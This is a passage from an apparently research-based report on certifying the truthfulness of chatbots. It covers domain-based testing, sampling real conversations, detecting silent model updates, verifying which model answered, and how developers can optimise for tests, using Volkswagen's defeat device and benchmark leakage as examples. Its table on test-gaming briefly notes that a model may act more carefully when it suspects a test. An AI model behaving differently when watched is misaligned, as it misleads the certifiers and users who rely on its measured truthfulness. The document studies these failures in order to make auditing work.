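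The MASK results and the government institutes' joint tests suggest that pressure and instructions can change a model's answers a lot, and that automated graders agree with people less in some languages than in others. But many of MASK's prompts put much more pressure on the model than a leading question would, and the language tests measured safety rather than factual accuracy. The results give good reason to doubt that a rate measured on short, neutral questions in English applies to other kinds of questions or other languages, but a certifier can't use them to adjust that rate.

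### The case for a defined domain

Nessler and colleagues make the most thorough case that testing has to start by defining how a system will be used. All three work for or with TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing company that sells AI certification, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their argument can be judged on its merits.

A programmer writes an ordinary function with a goal in mind and can sometimes prove that it is correct. A machine learning model, however, comes out of an optimisation process that nobody can predict in detail, and small changes in the starting conditions can produce a very different model. It may handle three or four inputs correctly and fail on another that lies between them. Inspecting the design therefore can't establish how well the model works. Testers have to measure its performance statistically, as researchers measure a drug's effects in a randomised trial.

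A failure rate on a certificate is meaningful only for a defined population of uses. Nessler and colleagues imagine a knife that has learned to cut vegetables by training on apples, green broccoli and ripe watermelons. It squashes bent cucumbers and mostly fails outside the kitchen. Whether this knife cuts vegetables has no useful answer, but one can ask how likely it is to fail on a vegetable while someone prepares a meal in a private European household. The answer would probably differ for a restaurant or for a household in China.

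The first is a precise definition of the application domain. Nobody can write down the probability of every possible input, so the definition is a recipe for drawing one random case at a time. In the 2025 version, the recipe consists of the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, and the sampling procedure. For the scratch detector, it would specify such things as which machines make the parts, what resolution the photographs need, and whether to sample the two colours equally. Because the recipe is in words, people will read it slightly differently. Schweighofer and colleagues settle this by asking how an "average informed user" would understand it, much as courts ask what an average consumer would understand by a label.

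The developer then derives minimum performance requirements from the risks. In ordinary engineering, the risk analyst usually has to take the probability of a failure as given. Nessler and colleagues argue that, for a trained model, the analyst should work out what probability is tolerable and make that the target. For a truthfulness certificate, this would mean basing the 5% limit on how a false answer affects the people who receive it, and probably setting a lower limit for answers about drug doses.

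Finally, the tester draws a new, independent random sample from the domain and checks the model against the requirements. Nessler and colleagues reject permanent test sets for certification, however carefully constructed, because information about a fixed set sooner or later gets into the training, even if only through what the engineers know about it. An early version of a study on detecting pneumonia shows how easily such leaks happen. It split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at random, so images of the same patient ended up in both the training and validation data. Schweighofer and colleagues report that the model had learned to recognise features of individual patients and did worse once the researchers separated the patients properly.

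The tester may draw more cases from critical parts of the domain than their share of it, as long as the calculation corrects for this. For instance, a laboratory could ask 1,000 questions about medicine to measure the rate for medicine precisely, then weight that rate by medicine's share of the domain when computing the average.

The argument about percentages is convincing, since a figure of 4.1% is not much use without a description of the questions it covers. A weakness is that the developer has a say in defining the domain. A narrow definition makes the test easier to pass, and a buyer who sees only the mark won't know what the definition left out. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have come across mismatches between testing and intended use. Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes, including a system that its developer trained and tested only on data from the German-speaking countries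 but meant to sell across Europe. Another is the use of test images in which filters imitate difficult operating conditions that the camera never recorded. The certifier therefore has to compare the definition with how the developer sells the product.

### How the scheme has been used

TÜV AUSTRIA and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz began work on a catalogue of requirements in 2019 and published an outline in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021). The catalogue was then limited to non-critical applications of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers. In 2023, Nessler and colleagues reported several pilot projects and described the resulting certificate as the only one on the market to cover both the quality of the AI product and how its developer worked.

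The scheme now belongs partly to TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a company press release from September, refers to numerous projects without naming any. In November, another company release, pressetext's *Vertrauenswürdige KI für die Wärmewende*, reported that the heating software Entropia had passed an inspection against the catalogue. Entropia forecasts the heat demand of a biomass or district heating plant's customers, and the plant's operator uses the forecast to plan production. The inspectors checked its performance guarantees and the boundary between the AI forecasts and the rest of the system. The AI has no control over the plant's safety functions.

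This is almost an ideal case for the method. The inputs are weather forecasts and plant measurements, the domain is a set of heating plants, and the operator learns within a day or so how much heat people used. By contrast, a question to a chatbot may have no recorded right answer.

It isn't clear how far the scheme extends to chatbots. On 3 December, pressetext's *Geprüfte KI-Sicherheit statt Black Box*, also a TRUSTIFAI release, said the scheme covers systems based on generative AI and has 56 test categories. TÜV AUSTRIA's undated web page lists categories that also add up to 56 but says certification is limited to supervised learning. The page may be out of date. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that the catalogue is not public, so outsiders can't check by reading the requirements. Other certifiers can't apply the catalogue either,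 so nobody can test whether two of them would reach the same verdict.

Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme was not accredited in 2025, and they ask readers to understand "certification" as a statement that a system meets the catalogue's requirements. They leave foundation models without a specific intended use, the kind behind general chatbots, to future work.

### Whether a general chatbot has a domain

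Some people would go further and say that a general-purpose model has no domain to sample, so no honest certifier could certify it. Nessler and colleagues give the best reason for this view, though their own conclusion is more moderate. A medical system gets its inputs from a patient's body and a self-driving car from the road, but a chatbot gets them from a person who can type anything and who changes the question if the answer disappoints. In effect, the user searches the model's possible answers for one that suits them, and a random sample of questions can't predict what that search will find.

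They accept, however, that a tester can sample typical first prompts and check whether the answers are factually correct, and they consider this restricted use a possible basis for certification. They also suggest that any legal requirement should cover only unethical output that the system produces unasked, not output that a user deliberately extracts. An equivalent rule for truthfulness would not count a chatbot's claim that the moon is hollow if a user had spent an hour coaxing it into saying so. But a person who wrongly believes that smoke alarms last 20 years can push a model towards a falsehood without meaning to, and that person needs the certificate more than most. A scheme could cover leading questions from honestly mistaken users and exclude deliberate attacks, provided it defined the difference clearly enough for two testers to draw similar samples.

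The claim that there is no domain is also too strong, because last month's conversations with a chatbot are a definite population that anyone with access could sample at random. The difficulties are that the population changes, only the developer can see it, and the average rate may apply to few users. In the example, the rate is 8.4% across all users but 15% for a person who asks only about the news.

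Certifiers can get round these difficulties by certifying applications instead of models. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, has an intended use, such as answering questions about medicines in German, and the pharmacy can make the software decline other subjects and restart long conversations. The whole Austrian method then applies. Organisations including Austria's Know Center, a research centre, already certify AI applications, according to ORF's *Gütesiegel für vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026). However, every application needs its own test, and the general chatbots that people consult about everything would remain uncertified.

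### Sampling real conversations

For a general chatbot, the certifier could sample the questions users ask, with their consent. Evans and colleagues suggested searching the first few hundred conversations after release. A sample of that size would be enough to find a common fault but too small to check a 5% limit, because the standard uncertainty with 300 answers is about 1.3 percentage points.

Real conversations can also help before release. The certifier could take recent first prompts from users of an older model and put them to the new one. Prompts collected after the new model's training ended would meet Nessler and colleagues' demand for a fresh sample. Later messages are harder to reuse because users wrote them in response to the old model's replies, and they may make no sense if the new model answers differently. Tests of whole conversations therefore have to wait until after release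 or use people or software to play the users.

Asking for consent also biases the sample. If people with medical questions agree to take part half as often as everyone else, medicine makes up about 18% of the sample instead of 30%, and the measured rate is 8.8% instead of 8.4%. The certifier can correct this if the developer's software counts all conversations by subject and passes on only the totals. But if the people who decline have rarer or more embarrassing illnesses, their medical questions will differ from those in the sample, and the certifier cannot detect that difference from the totals.

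Grading is also more expensive than in an ordinary test, because real questions come without an answer key. If a checker needs 15 minutes for each answer, 2,000 answers take 500 hours. Schweighofer and colleagues have a partial solution for systems whose results are costly to check, which is to monitor the inputs. They cite a theorem that limits how much a model's error can change:

|error in test − error in use| ≤ *d*

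*d* is the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs. For a list of subjects, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between each subject's share in the test and in use. In the example, the shares differ by 40, 10 and 30 points, so *d* is at least 40 points. The theorem's upper limit on the rate in use is then at least 44.1%, which is too high to be informative. If the certifier also knows that every subject's rate is between 2% and 15%, and that the questions within each subject are similar in test and use, the rate can change by at most 0.40 × 13, or 5.2 points, compared with the actual change of 4.3 points.

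Monitoring of this kind works best as an alarm. When the mix of subjects shifts by more than an agreed amount, the certifier grades a small new sample to find out whether the change is harmful. But the monitoring would miss a change in the right answers. If the prime minister resigns, for example, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes, even if users keep asking the same question.

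Adjudicating disputed statements doesn't require a definition of the domain. An adjudicator can rule on the answer to a leading question in the fortieth message of a conversation in Finnish, because someone has reported it. But adjudication can't produce a false-statement rate, because forty upheld complaints might come from a thousand false statements or a million, depending on how many users noticed and reported them. The complaints are more useful for finding what the test left out. If 30 of the 40 concern boat engines, the certifier should add boat engines to the next test and exclude them from the certificate until it has a result.

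## Whether a certificate survives a model update

Even when the questions are well chosen, test results apply only to the model that answered them, and the developer may replace that model within weeks. The fifth condition for an informative certificate is therefore that the model in use is the one the laboratory tested. Physical products change too, for instance when a factory switches to a cheaper sensor, so certifiers carry out follow-up checks, which they call surveillance.

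### From a single test to regular checks

The standard ISO/IEC 17067 sorts product certification schemes into types, mainly by how much checking follows the first evaluation. The types below come from the 2013 edition (ISO, 2013). A draft revision, *Conformity assessment* (ISO, 2025), still has a chapter on scheme types.

| Type | Checks after the first evaluation | Equivalent for a language model |
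|---|---|---|
| 1a | None; the certificate covers only the type tested | One test of one version |
| 1b | None; the certificate covers one whole batch | One version, wherever it runs |
| 2 | Samples bought on the market | Questions asked through ordinary user accounts |
| 3 | Samples from the factory, and checks on production | Tests before each release, and checks on how the developer makes releases |
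| 4 | Samples from the factory, the market or both, and checks on production | Tests before and after release, and checks on how the developer makes releases |
| 5 | As type 4, plus audits of the management system | As type 4, plus audits of the developer's procedures |
| 6 | Checks on a service or process | Checks on a chatbot as a continuing service |

Most published tests of language models resemble type 1a. For physical goods, type 5 is the most thorough, and Singapore Standards eShop's *TR ISO/IEC TR 17026:2017* (2017) lists a 38-page worked example of such a scheme. Samples from the market are valuable because the manufacturer doesn't choose them and because they show what customers get, not just what the factory was making on the day of the visit.

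Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a management system certificate lasts three years. Auditors examine the organisation before certifying it, return at least once a year, and carry out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. Yearly visits suit an organisation whose procedures change slowly, but at Google's recent pace of four models in seven weeks, about 30 models would appear between yearly audits.

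### What counts as the same model

A chatbot's answer depends on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and on everything the developer has built around them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model, changes to the surrounding system and differences between the places where people use it. A certificate would therefore have to record several parts of the system.

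| Part | Example of a change | What the certificate could record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining, or compression to save computing power | A code computed from the files |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | A new instruction to sound more confident | The exact text |
| Search tools | A different search engine | The engine and its settings |
| Filters | A stricter rule for blocking replies | The version and thresholds |
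| Router | More questions go to a cheaper model | The list of models and the routing rule |
| Reasoning setting | Less working-out before each answer | The setting |

A model's name is a poor substitute for such a record. By Abraham and Bucknall's reading of DeepSeek's release notes, the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over 19 months in 2024 and 2025. The same weights can also produce different answers under different content filters or system prompts. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts on three occasions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

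Search is the hardest part of a certified system to keep fixed. The certificate can name the search engine, but web pages change every day, so a model with search can start giving a false answer even when the developer has changed nothing.

If every change ended the certificate, even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would end it. A certifier of smoke alarms avoids this by judging which changes matter. A new casing colour, for example, doesn't affect how the alarm detects smoke. Nobody can make that judgement about a language model just by looking at the change, because training on one subject can alter behaviour on others.

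*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that a quick check can mislead. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested them on unrelated matters, such as whether they complied with harmful requests. One of the models can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its behaviour didn't measurably change even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but it did at 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew.

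These were small models that Kaplan altered deliberately, and the tests did not measure false statements. Still, a certifier has good reason to test every reasoning setting that customers can choose. An overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, two of the seven kinds of behaviour Kaplan measured shifted clearly, but the average across all seven stayed the same.

### How often deployed models change

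The best-known early measurement, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse.

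Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was checking whether the number was prime. The June model also put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the test program from running it. A later version of the paper included numbers that were not prime, and the fall in accuracy was smaller, from 84% to 51%. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but much of the apparent loss of ability came from the test.

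More recent studies have better methods. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which other companies' software reaches a model. Some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely first words or word fragments of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a lasting shift suggests that something has changed. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which many companies host. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

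The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. The researchers also set a high threshold, so they may have missed smaller changes. One hosting company, Nebius AI, told them it regularly makes changes but would not give details.

Some model names do not refer to a fixed model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of "gpt-5-chat-latest" from August and October 2025, in which a simulated user drifted into delusions or conspiracy theories over 20 turns. In August, the model encouraged this about ten times as much as it resisted, and in October the balance was reversed. A second model, ChatGPT-4o, behaved much the same in both months, so a difference between the two rounds of testing is unlikely to explain the change. The word "latest" signalled that the model could change, but a certificate for that name would have covered two very different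 chatbots.

The apps that most people use can change even faster. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same requests to five chatbot set-ups twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026. He asked them to score the effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 imaginary reforms, and found three changes in the services:

- Mistral moved his account to a new version of its app. The chatbot's comments on the presidential actions became almost three times as long, and its confidence in those scores fell by about a point on a five-point scale.
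- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data. Its comments were also about 16% longer on those days.
- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave many more neutral scores. It then returned to normal, and Vasilyev doesn't know why.

Apart from these episodes, the chatbots were fairly stable. No score is right or wrong, so the study can't show whether any chatbot became less truthful. A drop in confidence like Mistral's might even reduce false statements, if the model answers "I don't know" more often.

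Together, the studies suggest that a certificate is easiest to maintain for a dated model version that programmers access directly. For a consumer app, the certifier has to expect unannounced changes.

### Four ways to handle updates

The simplest rule is to retest every version. Each new version gets its own certificate, and the old certificate stays valid as long as the old version is available. For deepseek-chat, this would have meant ten tests in 19 months, which a large developer could easily afford.

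The pass mark is a bigger problem than the cost. If the 95% upper bound on a model's rate of false answers must be no higher than 5%, the model can give at most 85 false answers in a test of 2,000 independent questions with perfect grading. A model with a true rate of 4% fails this test about a quarter of the time, and ten successive versions with that rate have only about a 5% chance of all passing. Larger tests would reduce this problem.

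Retesting can also delay improvements. When a model gives a dangerous answer about a drug, users are better off if the developer corrects it immediately and the laboratory tests the correction afterwards.

A second approach is to retest only after important changes. Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

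CERRE describes several cases that are harder to classify. An employer might retrain its recruitment software on the past year's applications, or lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. The supplier might replace the language model inside the software. Whether a change requires a new assessment depends partly on whether the first assessment allowed for it, so a provider can avoid later assessments by describing its plans broadly at the start.

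This rule is hard to apply to general chatbots because they normally have no first assessment to compare with. A truthfulness certificate would provide one, but the certifier would still have to test whether a change had affected truthfulness. The practical solution is to use a cheap test to decide when an expensive one is necessary.

Abraham and Bucknall propose something similar for disclosure. The developer would log every change to a component such as the system prompt, update its documentation when behaviour drifts beyond a threshold, and repeat the full evaluation after a large change in capabilities or refusals. A truthfulness scheme could require a short test after every logged change, and a full test if the system did poorly on the short one. A developer might then tune its updates to the short test, so its questions would have to change.

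The third approach is to approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices that use AI, under a "predetermined change control plan". Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). As *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* explains, a plan describes the permitted modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will test them and what results they must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new application.

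Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease, has had such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The plan also required comparing the new version with the previous one for different groups of patients.

A plan for updating a chatbot with a truthfulness certificate should hold every update to the original 5% limit and add a limit for each subject. If the plan only required each update to be no more than 0.3 percentage points worse than the version before, ten updates could raise the false-statement rate from 3% to 6% without breaking the rule. The plan might allow the developer to add newer training documents or change the tone of replies, but not to replace the search engine or let the model answer questions about a new subject.

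These plans are still unusual even in medicine. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024, of which only 28 had such a plan. A medical device also has a narrow purpose, which makes it easier to predict what an update might affect.

Updating one part of a system can also cause errors in another part. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates the risk of surgery and another uses the rating to decide when to alert the nurses. An approved update improves the ratings but shifts their distribution, so the second system may start to miss patients even though it hasn't changed. Similarly, in a chatbot with search, a search engine that returns longer documents may be better by itself, but the language model may misread those documents more often. The test should therefore always cover the complete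 chatbot.

The fourth approach is to certify how the developer makes its updates. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which shares the initials BSI with the British company, has a guideline for secure software development called TR-03185. According to Fiscal Requirements' *BSI enables faster software updates without recertification*, a manufacturer whose process is certified under this guideline can update a certified product without having it recertified or even notifying the office. The process certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year. The office began a voluntary pilot for health apps in February 2026.

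A similar certificate for an AI developer would have some value. Auditors could check who is allowed to change the system prompt, whether a second person has to approve the change, and whether the developer can restore the previous version. Controls like these might have prevented the Grok incidents.

But a good development process doesn't show that a model is truthful, just as an ISO 9001 certificate doesn't show that a manufacturer's smoke alarms work. Software engineers know many practices that prevent security faults, and they can often trace a fault to particular lines of code. Nobody has a comparable list of practices that reliably produces a truthful language model.

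Auditors could require the developer to test truthfulness before each release and to hold back any model that fails. The certificate would then be informative mainly because of that test, and an independent tester would have to repeat it from time to time. The German BSI already evaluates both the product and the manufacturer's development process in its scheme for mobile network equipment.

For a consumer chatbot, the most workable arrangement is probably a change plan with fixed limits, plus regular independent tests of the public service. Process audits would also be useful. For a dated version that is rarely updated, retesting after each update is simpler and easier for a buyer to understand.

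### Catching a change with 500 questions

Suppose a certified chatbot gives false answers to 4% of questions, and an unannounced update raises this to 6%. The certifier asks 500 new questions every month through ordinary accounts. It wants a false alarm in no more than about 5% of the months in which nothing has changed, so it sets the alarm at

4% + 1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) = 5.44%

In practice, this means 28 or more false answers. After the update, the standard uncertainty of a month's result is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500), or 1.06 percentage points. The chance of an alarm is

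Φ((6 − 5.44) / 1.06) = 70%

(An exact calculation with whole numbers of answers gives 67%.) Later tests can still catch a change that the first test misses. The chance of at least one alarm is 91% after two months and 97% after three.

A certifier that audited once a year could ask all 6,000 questions at once. It would almost certainly notice the change, but by then the model would have been giving the extra false answers for six months on average.

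| Schedule | Chance that each test catches the rise | Average time until a test catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions a month | 70% | About 4 weeks |
| 6,000 questions once a year | More than 99% | About 6 months |
| 500 questions once a year | 70% | About 11 months |

If users ask a million questions a day, the update produces 20,000 extra false answers daily. That adds up to about 560,000 before the monthly tests detect the increase, compared with 3.6 million under the larger yearly test. An audit of the management system alone might miss the increase unless the developer had measured and recorded it.

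Monthly testing will also raise false alarms about honest developers' models. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, a model that never changes has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a second test, not to the loss of the certificate. If the second test has 2,000 new questions and the same 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model has about a 3% chance over a year of failing both tests in the same month. The second test would confirm a real rise to 6% about 99% of the time.

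The 70% figure assumes that the questions are independent. If related questions double the variance, as in the earlier example of questions about the same drug, the figure falls to about 49%. The certifier can avoid this by asking only one question on each topic. It could also repeat some questions from month to month, as Kaplan did when comparing models before and after training. Differences in question difficulty then cancel out, and so do the grader's errors if they stay the same. But the developer will see the repeated questions in its records and may train on them.

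Small or brief changes are more likely to go undetected. A rise from 4% to 4.5% sets off the monthly alarm only about 15% of the time, although the certifier can detect it by combining results over a year. An episode like the one with Opus 5 is harder to detect. If a model's rate rises to 6% for one week, a test on a single day has about a 16% chance of falling in that week and detecting the rise. Spreading the 500 questions over the month does no better, because the three normal weeks dilute the result.

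### Checking which model answered

Regular tests show whether a service is still truthful on average, but a user may want to know whether the certified model wrote a particular answer. Outsiders currently cannot check this. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine AI providers and found that none lets an outsider link an answer to the exact version behind a published evaluation. Seven of the nine also run public chatbots, and none of the seven discloses which dated version its chatbot uses.

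A signed version identifier would help users check that the model answering them is the one that was certified. The laboratory would compute a hash of the model it tested, a short code that changes if the model's files change, and the certifier would publish it. The provider would attach a digitally signed hash of the model in use to every answer, and the user's browser would compare it with the published one. Replicate, a company that hosts models, already identifies each model version by a hash and keeps older versions available. The signature proves that the provider made the statement but not that the statement is true, although a false statement would be strong evidence against the provider later.

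Trusted hardware could remove some of the need to believe the provider. A chip computes the hash as it loads the model, then signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. The provider can't use that key to sign a different hash unless someone finds a flaw in the chip. The hash does not reveal the weights, so the developer can keep them secret. But the signature covers only what the chip loads. If the system prompt, filters or router run elsewhere, the provider can change them without changing the hash. No chip can certify the contents of a search result either.

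A purely mathematical proof is also possible. Chauvin and colleagues describe zkLLM, which proves that a particular model produced an answer, but each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, far too slow for a chatbot. Their own method, which tracks probabilities, costs about $0.14 a year for each endpoint. A laboratory could record the tested model's probabilities and compare them with those from the public service. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through one large marketplace return probabilities, and a dishonest provider could learn to recognise the test prompt, the letter "x".

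Until providers adopt one of these systems, certifiers will have to rely on audits and the threat of withdrawing the certificate, as Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021. An auditor can inspect the provider's records of which model handled each request and ask questions from ordinary accounts to check whether the records are plausible.

Test questions alone are a weak way to detect a partial substitution of the model. Suppose a provider quietly sends 5% of its traffic to a cheaper model that gives false answers 20% of the time. The overall rate of false answers rises only from 4% to 4.8%, and the monthly test of 500 questions has about a 25% chance of raising an alarm. The auditor needs the records to find out what caused the rise.

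The certification contract also has to permit the tests. Six of the nine providers have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could cover benchmarking. Without an exemption, a certifier who asked questions through an ordinary account might lose it.

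## Developers who optimise for the test

Even if a certifier can test the public chatbot, it can't assume that a good score means the chatbot is truthful, because the developer knows a test is coming and wants to pass. The sixth condition was that the developer did not get its result by fitting the model to the test. Some fitting is harmless. If a test covered everything users ask, a developer could only train for it by making the model more truthful. But developers usually have easier ways to pass.

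### Four ways to get a better score

A developer can train a model on the test questions, test many versions and report the best, or tune the model to the scoring in ways that don't help users. The model may also behave differently when somebody is testing it. All four problems have equivalents in the testing of physical products.

| | Physical product | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | A helmet maker learns where the laboratory will strike and thickens the shell only there | The training data include the test questions and their answers |
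| Selection | An alarm maker tries out 100 alarms and sends the laboratory the ten most sensitive | A developer tests 27 versions and publishes one score |
| Tuning to the metric | An alarm maker chooses the pitch that gives the highest meter reading, although many older people hear a lower one better | A model guesses when unsure because wrong answers cost nothing |
| Recognising the test | A car runs its emission controls fully only in the laboratory | A model is more careful when it suspects a test |

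Leaks can happen by accident, and the other three can happen without anyone thinking of them as cheating. A certifier therefore can't rely on good intentions, even if it has reason to believe the developer has them. Lying on an application, which once got Energy Star labels for products that did not exist, is a separate problem.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed

The best-documented case is Volkswagen's, because the company admitted the facts in a plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. In 2006, Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. Its supervisors realised they could not design one that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers.

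American regulators tested cars on rollers, using a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised this pattern. During a test, the car ran its emission controls fully and met the limit. On the road, it ran them much less effectively and sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. Some engineers objected, but in November 2006 a supervisor in charge of engine development told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

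In 2012, parts of some customers' Volkswagens began to fail. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. To detect tests more reliably, they added a check for steering wheel movement, because drivers don't steer during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance and told customers that it was an improvement.

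The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, exposed the difference by hiring engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions in ordinary driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they rented two diesel vehicles, got a third from a private owner and fitted all three with portable instruments. On five routes in California, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly stayed within the limit, except on a hilly rural route. But in the official test, at a Californian regulator's laboratory, the two worst cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, about half the limit or less. The study did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*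 (2015) identifies the two cars as Volkswagens.

The measurements showed a gap but not its cause, which took another 16 months to establish. As regulators asked increasingly specific questions, Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that it knew did not address the real cause. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015, an employee defied his instructions and told California's regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen admitted to the software two weeks later. It had sold about 585,000 cars with such software in the United States, including Audis and Porsches.

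### Europe's road test

European regulators had known for years that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and had begun work on a road test in January 2011. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) made the test's results binding. It set the road limit for nitrogen oxides by multiplying the laboratory limit, 80 milligrams per kilometre, by a "conformity factor". DieselNet's guide to the test, *EU*, lists the factors.

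| Stage | Conformity factor | Highest permitted road result |
|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP, from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Euro 6d, from January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e, adopted in 2022 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

The factor of 2.1 was mainly a concession that gave manufacturers time to adapt. The later factors cover the extra uncertainty of portable instruments, so, as in guarded rejection, a car fails only if its result exceeds the limit by more than the allowance for error. In 2020, the European Parliament voted to abolish the allowance from the end of September 2022, but national governments replied that the instruments were still too inaccurate. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) instead reduced it after two reviews of the instruments' performance. The next European Union rules, Euro 7, keep the road test.

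A road test has no fixed pattern of speeds for software to recognise, although the rules limit how testers may drive. According to DieselNet, road testing forced manufacturers to fit more robust exhaust treatment and greatly improved compliance, so optimising for the test meant building a cleaner car.

The 2023 regulation also deals with the problem that delayed the American investigation. Manufacturers must document any strategy that changes a car's emission controls in particular conditions. The documentation must be detailed enough for an independent tester to judge whether a high reading comes from a declared strategy or possibly from cheating software. An AI developer could similarly have to declare everything that changes a chatbot's answers depending on the circumstances, such as a router that sends some questions to a cheaper model. If the chatbot then behaved differently in use than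 in testing, and nothing declared explained the difference, that would be more suspicious.

### When the test questions leak

Public test questions can easily end up in training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens: a web crawler copies the test files, blog posts and teaching materials discuss the questions, or datasets for later training include similar ones. Some developers add test questions on purpose to improve their scores.

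*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with answers, none of which were in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

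When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average score on 20 tests fell from 85 to 69, moving ERNIE from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. This penalty is too harsh as a measure of ability, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions anyway. But the method also misses any question that a model learned from but can't recite.

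*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much leaked answers raise a model's test score. Singh invented programming tasks with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one, then trained two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. The copy that had seen a task's answer was 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points more accurate on it, depending on the model and the type of task. Because the tasks were artificial, these figures can't be used to correct a real score. But the advantage was almost as large after Singh reworded the tasks, so a certifier can't make leaked questions safe by paraphrasing them.

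Leaks affect a truthfulness test in an odd way. A model that has learned the answers does know those facts, and it tells the truth when it repeats them. The result is misleading only because the test questions no longer represent the others. Suppose a model gives false answers to 6% of questions in general but has learned the answers to 30% of the test. Its measured rate is then

0.70 × 6% = 4.2%

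and with 2,000 independent questions and perfect grading it passes the 5% limit.

A developer can also tune a model to a test without using any of its questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment that slightly changed 89 familiar programming tasks. The success rate of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 68%. The changes may have made some tasks harder for any model, but a drop this large suggests part of the original score came from familiarity with the test.

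### The best of ten versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by their wins, adjusted for the strength of their opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test versions privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images.

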